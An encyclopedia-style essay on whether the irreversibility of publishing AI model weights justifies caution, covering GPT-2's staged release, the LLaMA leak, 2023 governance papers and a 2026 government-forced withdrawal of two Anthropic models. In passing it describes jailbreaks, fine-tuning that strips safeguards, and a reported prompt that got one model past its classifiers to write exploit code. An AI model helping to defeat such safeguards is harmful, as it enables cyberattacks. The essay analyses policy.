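# Irreversibility of model weight release as an argument in open-weights policy

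## What a developer gives up by publishing model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. This irreversibility has figured in arguments over AI policy since 2019, when the American company OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and published smaller versions first. Advocates of caution argue that release requires more care because it cannot be undone. Critics answer that all published knowledge is permanent, or that any one release adds little to what people can already do. Both sides rely on some account of what a developer gives up at release.

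### Weights, and the ways to release them

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives roughly this account in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, and adds that the training data and the model's architecture (the plan of the calculation) also affect performance. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 legal essay from Harvard Law Review, notes in a footnote that the weights and architecture together are the complete working model for someone who only wants to use it.

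A model's weights are stored as a file. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and at two bytes each they take up 810 gigabytes. Copying a file of that size is easy, but running the model takes expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at two bytes per weight the model needs at least eleven of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $300,000. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the file size and lowers the processor cost to about $200,000. Much smaller models run on a personal computer.

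An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stronger claim. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that the term traditionally includes the materials needed to study, modify and rebuild the system, and the freedom to use and share it. Many open-weight developers keep their training data and code private, and some attach licences that restrict use. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send it text and receive replies over the internet without seeing the weights.

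Most developers have options between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights. The researcher Irene Solaiman described a gradient of release in 2023, which Toh and Jain (2026) summarise in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* as six steps: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights, and fully open. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers. It can publish parts of a system over months, so that problems with one part can appear before it releases the next. It can also publish a base model and keep the polished product built on it private. Companies decide this model by model. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released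 the latest flagship of the series in late 2026 without its weights.

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs a copy on its own servers. That company can monitor how its customers use the model and cut off their access, but it can't control anyone else's copy.

### The controls that end with a download

Toh and Jain write that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit how fast people use it, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They write that the developer loses all of these abilities for any copy someone has downloaded. The table lists the main ones, and its right-hand column shows what, if anything, the developer keeps.

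| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can log requests and look for signs of abuse | Nothing reports back to the developer |
| Rate limits | The provider caps how much each user can ask for | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
| Updated safeguards | The provider changes the model, or the filters around it, for all users at once | The developer can publish a better version, which the holder may ignore |
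| Banning users | The provider closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | The developer can stop distributing the file, but the copy still works |

The right-hand column describes copies. A developer that publishes weights and also runs its own service keeps all five controls over the service.

The loss happens when people download the file, not when the developer posts it. GitHub, the code-sharing site, told NTIA in a comment that most of what people post online stays obscure, and that wide availability depends on platforms and attention. A developer that deletes an unnoticed file after an hour may well succeed in withdrawing it. A well-known company that releases a strong model will not, since users who have the weights can pass them on by other routes even after Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, takes them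 down. In December 2023, the French company Mistral AI bypassed hosting sites by releasing its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further on their own data (fine-tuning), merge it with other models, compress it, or connect it to tools so that it acts as an agent. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's safeguards. The developer's safety tests covered only the original model, and Toh and Jain stress that people can use altered versions without anyone testing them.

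Hosting gives a developer only partial control over a model. Users trick hosted models into forbidden answers with carefully built prompts, called jailbreaks, and researchers have removed protections from GPT-4 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But a hosting provider can notice such an attack and respond to it.

Users can benefit from the control a developer gives up. Solaiman and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own hardware can keep sensitive data there and use the same version for as long as they want, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

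### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil-society groups together, told NTIA that open release of weights "is irreversible", and listed this among the features that affect risk. NTIA itself describes released weights as hard to "un-release". Toh and Jain instead use "irreversible" to describe the removal of a model's protections once its weights are public. The irreversibility argument can refer to at least four different claims, and people who use it seldom say which one they mean.

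The narrowest claim about irreversibility is that the developer cannot recall copies of the weights. This is close to certain once many people have them, and establishing it doesn't require evidence about what the model can do.

The survival of copies does not establish the larger claim that the model's capabilities stay available to anyone who wants them. A copy is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it, and an old model's abilities may matter to nobody once better models are easy to get. Capabilities can also remain available after a model is successfully withdrawn, because other models may do the same things, or a rival may have trained its own model on the hosted model's answers to a large number of questions, a technique called distillation. Whether a release adds any lasting capability therefore depends on what else is available, now and later.

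A developer that publishes weights also gives up the ability to repair every copy of the model. If someone finds a flaw after release, such as a phrase that defeats the safeguards, the developer can correct its own version but not the copies other people hold. This is a serious problem mainly when the holder benefits from the flaw or has stopped paying attention. A hospital that runs the model for its own staff has strong reason to install the corrected version, though it may be slow to do so, while a fraudster who relies on the flaw would want to keep the old one.

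Finally, people sometimes mean that harm already done cannot be undone, as when data has been stolen. But this is as true of hosted models as of open-weight ones, and of most technologies. A provider that switches off a hosted model prevents further harm through that model but does not reverse earlier harm. Anyone who argues against publishing weights because harm is permanent also has to make one of the other three claims to explain why weights are special.

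### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two leading hosted models within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

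Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown covers the legal details in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running.

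On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, but National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted later that month that only approved US institutions could use Mythos 5.

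Anthropic used the interval to fix the reported flaw. Much of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect each exchange and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work. Every user got the change at once, without installing anything.

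In this case, the provider could both withdraw access and make repairs. It is less clear whether the shutdown made any capability unavailable. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including weaker ones of its own and of its competitors, could reproduce the one exploit in the report. The company ran those tests itself and published them during a dispute over whether the order was justified. The order also did not reverse any damage that may have been done with either model between 9 and 12 June.

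If Anthropic had instead posted Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the same letter could have made the company close its own service and delete the file from its own pages, and the government could have pressed hosting sites to delete their copies. But anyone who had downloaded the weights in those three days could have gone on using them, and any agent already running on a private machine would have kept running. Neither the new classifier nor the old ones would have applied to these users, because the classifiers work in the service around the model and not in the weights. Anyone with the file would have had the model underneath Mythos 5, with no safeguards except whatever refusals it had learned in training. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If that is right, publication would have left people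 with an ability that no rival model offered at the time.

The order would also have had a weaker legal basis. The letter relied partly on a section of the Export Administration Regulations that lets the Commerce Department demand a licence for any item subject to those regulations. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, a rule of the department's export-control bureau, BIS, unclassified software and technology fall outside the regulations, with some exceptions, once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. For this reason, the export control on model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May did not cover published open-weight models, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explained. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason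 that nobody can contain worldwide distribution after publication. Lutnick also cited a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, which the government might have tried to stretch to published weights. Even a court victory would not have retrieved any copies. The government could still have put pressure on the companies that host models, on licence terms and on hardware. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

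Export controls apply more naturally to private weights than to hosted access. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export-control bureau treated remote use of software as not being an export, and an Anthropic customer sued over the June directive partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's powers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreign national the weights themselves probably does count as releasing the technology. If Anthropic had been planning to publish the weights, a letter on 8 June would therefore have had a firmer legal basis than the one it received, and would have covered the only copies. Four days later, with the weights public, the published-software rule would have been an obstacle. Weights posted under a licence that forbids redistribution would be a harder case, since the rule exempts only what the public may pass on freely.

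## How the argument took shape, from GPT-2 to the governance papers of 2023

OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse and wanted people to have time to discuss what such models would mean. It did not cite the irreversibility of release as a reason. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, spelled out that argument in 2022, and during 2023 two groups of governance researchers combined it with claims about removable safeguards and unforeseen abilities.

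### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, also called parameters, and could continue a typed prompt for several paragraphs. On familiar subjects, the text was reasonable about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and automated spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI published a much smaller version with a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but wrote that withholding the weights limits how many groups will do so at first and "gives the AI community more time to have a discussion".

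At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it named the plan "staged release", in which a developer publishes a family of models gradually so that people can assess each one and watch its effects before the next appears. GPT-2 came out in four stages.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published or did alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A technical paper and code for generating text |
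| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions; outside partners got access to the two larger ones |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template contract for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's early posts list the first three GPT-2 models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the last release on 5 November.

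OpenAI could not reverse any of these stages, so staging only let it decide whether to release the next version. In August OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan. This method works if misuse of the smaller model shows up early enough and resembles how people would misuse the larger one.

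OpenAI's partners supplied much of the evidence. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company thought a working detection system would need at least 99.9%.

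OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing spam and phishing but nobody writing code for it, and its final post reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, treated this finding cautiously because such monitoring tells you about amateurs, while state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

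OpenAI treated the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish. If people found the full model only slightly more convincing than one already public, publishing it would add little harm. This reasoning about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already allow, later became the main reply to the case for caution. It is weaker when a developer applies it stage by stage, because each release raises the baseline for the next and the developer cannot lower it again. A series of small steps could end at a release that the developer would have refused to make all at once.

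While OpenAI delayed the full release, other groups replicated GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. By November, people could download language models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release to give future developers a full test case. Solaiman and colleagues had already concluded that obscurity no longer offered protection, because OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, so a motivated group could replicate the rest. On that view, the February announcement was already hard to take back nine months before OpenAI released the full weights.

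Critics of the decision had expected this. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reported within a day of the announcement that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, disagreed about the model and was torn about OpenAI's motives. He estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $50,000 for ten rented servers with eight processors each, running for a month, and that trial and error might double that.

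A price of about $100,000 would shut out small organisations for a while, but it would not stop a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which Howard considered the most likely abuser. He also thought that the people such campaigns target would need the same tools to defend themselves. But he didn't want AI researchers to abandon the computer security norm that someone who finds a flaw gives others time to prepare before publishing the details. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

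Howard and OpenAI both expected GPT-2's abilities to spread before long, whatever OpenAI did, so they disagreed less than the public argument suggested. If they were right, it hardly mattered that OpenAI couldn't retrieve released copies, and the decision was about how many months people would have to prepare. This probably explains why permanence played so small a part in the 2019 dispute. Even the defences of OpenAI rested on other grounds. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued for the decision on the grounds that fake media had become easy to make and people relied heavily on social media for the truth. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* still described the staged release as a way to buy time. It also included a proposal for a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that outside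 auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering result.

### Shevlane and the donor who cannot change their mind

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) thought that the GPT-2 debate had focused too narrowly on which information a developer should publish. A file of weights is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without handing over the file. Shevlane named this approach structured access. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only through its own servers. Approved customers could use it for some purposes, such as extracting keywords. OpenAI banned others, such as spam, and judged borderline cases individually.

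Shevlane needed to show that selective publication could not do the same job. A government can disclose some facts and keep others secret, but practical know-how is harder to divide because the knowledge that allows the good uses also allows the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for that code online had the full model, and the rest could not use it to produce text at all.

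Shevlane then added that recipients can pass information on, and that "the donor of information cannot later change their mind". The second problem is an early form of the irreversibility argument. It matters, he argued, because developers are bad at forecasting what a technology will do before people use it, and because its effects can change later as new technologies combine with it or more people become willing to misuse it. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

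The argument therefore depends on the developer not knowing, at the time of release, what will follow. A developer who knew exactly could decide once and would have no need to revoke anything. The argument also applies to any published information, such as a chemical recipe, so it does not by itself justify special treatment for AI. On Shevlane's account, weights are different because anyone with the right computer can use them without learning anything from them.

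By his standard, GPT-2's release was not structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and nothing prevented people from modifying them once they were out. He considered whether a developer could keep some control over a model on the user's own machine, for example with licence keys that expire or encrypted weights that need a secret key. Some of these methods would restore a limited power to revoke access, but he thought them less secure than hosting and called the whole effort "an uphill struggle".

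Shevlane also answered the objection that structured access puts too much power in developers' hands. He argued that publishing weights lets each user do as they like with the model but gives nobody a say over what others do with it. Wide access also doesn't always help the weak, since an employee gains nothing when software for monitoring workers is publicly available. He thought it would be better for governments or an independent body to set the rules of access. Until such institutions exist, though, the company running the server sets them, and Shevlane described the field as in its infancy.

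### Gated downloads and the LLaMA leak

As a compromise, some developers hoped to give the weights only to people they had vetted. By 2023 Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, worked at Hugging Face. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) examined what a developer can still control at each of her six levels of access. She pointed out the loss of monitoring and safeguards, and also that licence terms are hard to enforce on downloaded models because nobody can see what every user does.

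She judged vetting "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloads, because researchers share things with one another and a developer cannot see them do it. She still thought it worth having because it slows the spread. Her example was the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, had planned in 2022 to offer hosted access first and publish the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them twelve days after the hosted version opened.

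Solaiman weighed the loss of control against the concentration of power in a few rich, mostly Western companies, which would decide how everyone else may study and use AI. She did not conclude that developers should keep models closed. In her review of releases from 2018 to 2022, she found that large companies had moved towards closed models after GPT-2, while smaller organisations founded on openness published most of the open ones.

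Her paper appeared in February 2023, the month Meta announced its language model LLaMA. Meta did not publish the weights, but researchers could apply for them under terms that barred them from sharing the files. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

LLaMA became a standard example because Meta had tried to limit access. It had chosen the recipients and set conditions, but copies still leaked within days. Giving weights to a limited group can therefore make them as hard to recall as publishing them would. The leak is much weaker evidence that the spread of weights is dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists it among AI capabilities that had spread beyond their makers, and notes that some of these cases might be harmless or even beneficial.

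The same list includes Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in March 2023 by training LLaMA further on answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models. They spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT. They soon took their model offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed on GitHub, where anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could use them. The permanent copy of LLaMA made it cheap to reproduce some of the abilities of a model whose weights had never left OpenAI.

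### The two governance papers of 2023

In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors cited the leak as part of a larger argument for regulating what they called frontier AI. They meant highly capable, general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think existing models had such abilities, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

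"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, bases its case on three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them. Preventing misuse of a widely used model is hard because people keep finding ways around its safeguards. Models also spread, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one.

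The argument from permanence combines the first problem with the third. Developers cannot test a general-purpose model for everything, and users keep discovering abilities and faults after release. They found, for instance, that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Further training and connections to outside tools can also add abilities that were absent during testing. Anderljung and colleagues concluded in a footnote that "we may not know how important nonproliferation of a model is until after" someone has published, reproduced or stolen it. This is Shevlane's point about ignorance, with an explanation of how the ignorance arises. The developer's tests describe the model at release, but copies still exist after those results go out of date.

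The paper made only a narrow recommendation about open models. It called publishing weights potentially "an important public good" and did not propose a general halt. For frontier models it borrowed a practice from security researchers, who keep a newly found flaw secret while the affected company prepares a fix. It suggested that it might be prudent to keep potentially dangerous abilities out of open release "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". Most of the paper concerns wider measures: government-backed safety standards, duties to report to regulators, and enforcement that might include licences.

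Under one of their proposed standards, developers should keep watching for new information about a deployed model, repeat the risk assessment when something significant turns up, and update the safeguards. A company that has published a model's weights can do all of this except update the safeguards on other people's copies.

Their evidence on proliferation supports both sides, however. They reported that other developers usually matched or improved on new results within one to two years, even when the original model was available only through its maker's servers. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model, Gopher, that outperformed it. If capabilities spread at that rate anyway, holding back the weights only delays the spread. But Gopher was fully closed on Solaiman's scale. The word "proliferation" covers both a second company having a private model of similar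 strength and everyone having one, though the first is a much smaller change.

That autumn, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) examined open release directly in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Three people who wrote the July paper, including Anderljung, also worked on this one. It defined foundation models as general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks, and used "open-source" loosely to mean making a model's weights and architecture freely available. Seger and colleagues compared publishing a model with offering it through structured access and found publication riskier in several ways. No method reliably stopped users from removing safeguards, and users with enough skill and computing power could also train the model to do harmful things it could not do before.

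They raised permanence only after that, writing that open-source release is "irreversible; there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize". They applied this to both recalling and correcting copies.

In this argument, permanence makes other dangers worse but creates none of its own. If a model's abilities were harmless and stayed harmless under modification, it would not matter that copies last for ever. The argument therefore depends on two other premises, that people can remove safeguards and that they can add abilities. These make it likely that a permanent release will include something the developer regrets. Both papers also accepted that models available in 2023 had probably not reached the level of most concern, so the argument was about future releases.

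Seger and colleagues held that open-sourcing had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. They asked developers and governments to recognise that some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source, "at least initially", though the same models may become safe to publish once society is more resilient and safety methods improve. They recommended that developers test both the model as released and what others could turn it into before deciding, and look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. They also wanted developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on when to release which parts of a model. Where the stakes are high enough, they thought, governments should enforce safety measures through liability law, licences or fines.

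### The signatories for openness

In one week in the autumn of 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110) and the British government held its AI Safety Summit. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, called this an important moment for the debate in *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a post of 7 November. It also hosted a public letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and Aaron Gokaslan, who had published a copy of GPT-2 four years earlier.

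The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models, but said the same is true of proprietary technology and that, in their experience, public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They called it naive, or even dangerous, to think that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm.

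Neither Anderljung's group nor Seger's had claimed that. Both wanted most models to stay open, and Seger's group proposed democratic oversight of decisions about the rest. But the letter did identify a weak point in the case for caution, which is who gets to decide. *Frontier AI Regulation* had several authors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies with a commercial interest in hosted models. The institutions that Shevlane had hoped would supervise access were still mostly proposals. A reader who distrusts those companies may reasonably see a permanent release as insurance, because the company cannot take the weights back.

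The two sides differed more directly over scrutiny. Seger and colleagues agreed that openness in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, since many people look for flaws and the fixes reach users. They doubted that this carries over to highly capable models, because these models' faults take longer to research and are often hard to correct, and users may never install the fixes. But even if old copies are never repaired, scrutiny can help improve the next model or build defences outside the model. OpenAI, for example, had said it released the full GPT-2 partly to help others detect its output.

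The letter did not discuss recall, so it did not address Seger's hardest case, in which outside researchers find a dangerous flaw in weights that thousands of people already hold. The signatories acknowledged that they differed on how developers should manage and release open models.

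## The case for settling safety before release

The governance papers of 2023 held that developers should take more care over a step they cannot undo. Two papers from 1974 help to estimate how much more, though both are about forests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. The authorities do not yet know what each choice is worth, and they cannot restore the forest once it is cleared. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should subtract something from the expected benefits of logging, because logging takes away the chance to choose differently when they know more.

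Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Economists call the value of waiting in such cases quasi-option value. The OECD names three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible commitment, and a chance to learn more before making it. Publishing weights is an irreversible commitment, and developers are uncertain what new models will do. It is less clear whether waiting would teach them anything useful.

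### What waiting is worth

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause a total harm of 200, and that one period of testing would reveal whether it is. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

A developer who publishes now gets 20 in benefits and faces an expected harm of 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the release is worth 10. A developer who waits loses the first period's benefit and then publishes only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Publishing now is slightly better, even though nobody can reverse it. The two choices would be equal if an unsafe model caused a harm of 210 instead of 200, and above 210 the developer should wait.

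The mistake Henry described is easy to make here. A developer who asks only whether release does more good than harm will publish whenever the possible harm is below 400, the point at which the expected harm (0.05 × 400) equals the benefit of 20. If the harm is between 210 and 400, publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting has a higher one.

Suppose the developer can withdraw the model after the first period, as the provider of a hosted model can, and that half of the harm would fall in each period. The developer gains 10 in the first period and an expected 9.5 in the second, because it continues only if the model proves safe. Subtracting the expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5 leaves 14.5. Publishing for good yields 4.5 less, which is the loss from irreversibility in this example.

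| Total harm if the model is dangerous | Publish now | Test first, publish if safe | Host now, withdraw if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 300 | 5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 400 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 600 | −10 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

How much irreversibility matters depends on when the harm arrives. If all 200 fell in the first period, withdrawal would prevent nothing, and hosting would be worth no more than publishing. The argument from permanence is therefore strongest for harms that build up slowly or begin only after someone finds a new use for the model. The last row of the table also shows that the developer of a hosted model can have good reason to test first, because being able to switch the model off doesn't help much if it does enough harm in the first weeks.

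In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes irreversibility in this sense as an amplifier of harm. He notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but does not call for a special protective principle.

The example has so far assumed that the developer's test is perfect. Suppose instead that it catches only half of all dangerous models, and that a dangerous model does the same total harm whenever it is released. If that harm is 300, waiting is worth 2.25 and publishing immediately is worth 5, because the developer who waits gives up a period of benefits and still publishes half of the dangerous models. With a test this weak, no level of harm in the example makes waiting better than both publishing now and never publishing. The case for settling safety before release therefore depends on good tests.

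Arrow and Fisher's result also assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. This is reasonable for a forest, whose value to hikers becomes clearer while it stands, but less so for an AI model, because users discover many of its abilities only after they get it. If use is the only way to learn about a model, a developer who lets no one use it will learn nothing by waiting.

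Hosting the model first partly answers this objection, because people can use the model while the developer watches and can still decide whether to release the weights. Suppose hosted access gives people only 6 of the 10 units of benefit in the first period, and the developer then publishes the weights if nothing has gone wrong. That is worth 6 + 9.5 − 5 = 10.5, still a little more than publishing at once. But a developer who watches hosted users learns little about what people would do with the model after removing its safeguards.

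### When the least cautious developer decides

The example has a single developer, but several companies may have models of similar strength, and if one of them publishes its weights, everyone has them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed decisions in which any member of a group can act alone and the result affects all of them. One of their cases is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits to the wild and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

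In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each member of a group wants to do what is best for everyone and honestly estimates the value of an act, with some random error. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would do one unit of net harm, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the release for a good one. The chance that at least one of N developers makes the mistake is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four developers and 82% for ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur without greed or recklessness, and they note that it is worse when nobody can reverse the act.

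The calculation treats the errors as independent. AI companies read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the effect. Commercial incentives have the opposite effect, since a company can profit from a release that leaves the public worse off.

The GPT-2 replications of 2019 fit the pattern, because Connor Leahy's decision to withhold his copy made little difference once another group had published its own. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels policy research organisation, describes a possible later case. Anthropic had warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek updated R1, an open-weight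 model that by July 2025 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. Özcan and colleagues concede that those tests do not match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk. The comparison shows that companies decide separately, but it leaves open whether R1 was as dangerous as Anthropic feared Opus 4 might be.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a developer in this position first share evidence and reasoning. If that fails, each developer can require a higher estimated value before acting, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own estimate because the highest bidder has probably overestimated. When the values of possible acts also vary around zero with a standard deviation of one, they calculate that each of two independent agents should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Developers can also leave the decision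 to a vote or an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, so that they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

National law offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country makes its own rule, the same problem arises between countries, and the country that likes an idea most is the most likely to allow it. Since people anywhere can download published weights, one permissive country with a capable developer would be enough to make a model available worldwide.

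The curse also works in reverse. When any one member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and good things fail to happen too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A rule that allowed the release of weights only if every government agreed would have the same fault. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that people who ignored their peers have done a good deal of good in the past, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember such rebels' successes better than their failures, and that a bias towards acting can exist even if it has sometimes done good.

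### Who has to prove what

Few advocates of caution want to abolish open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a few people have proposed policies under which open-weight models could not exist, but that all of them describe this as collateral damage. Advocates differ mainly over who must prove what before a release.

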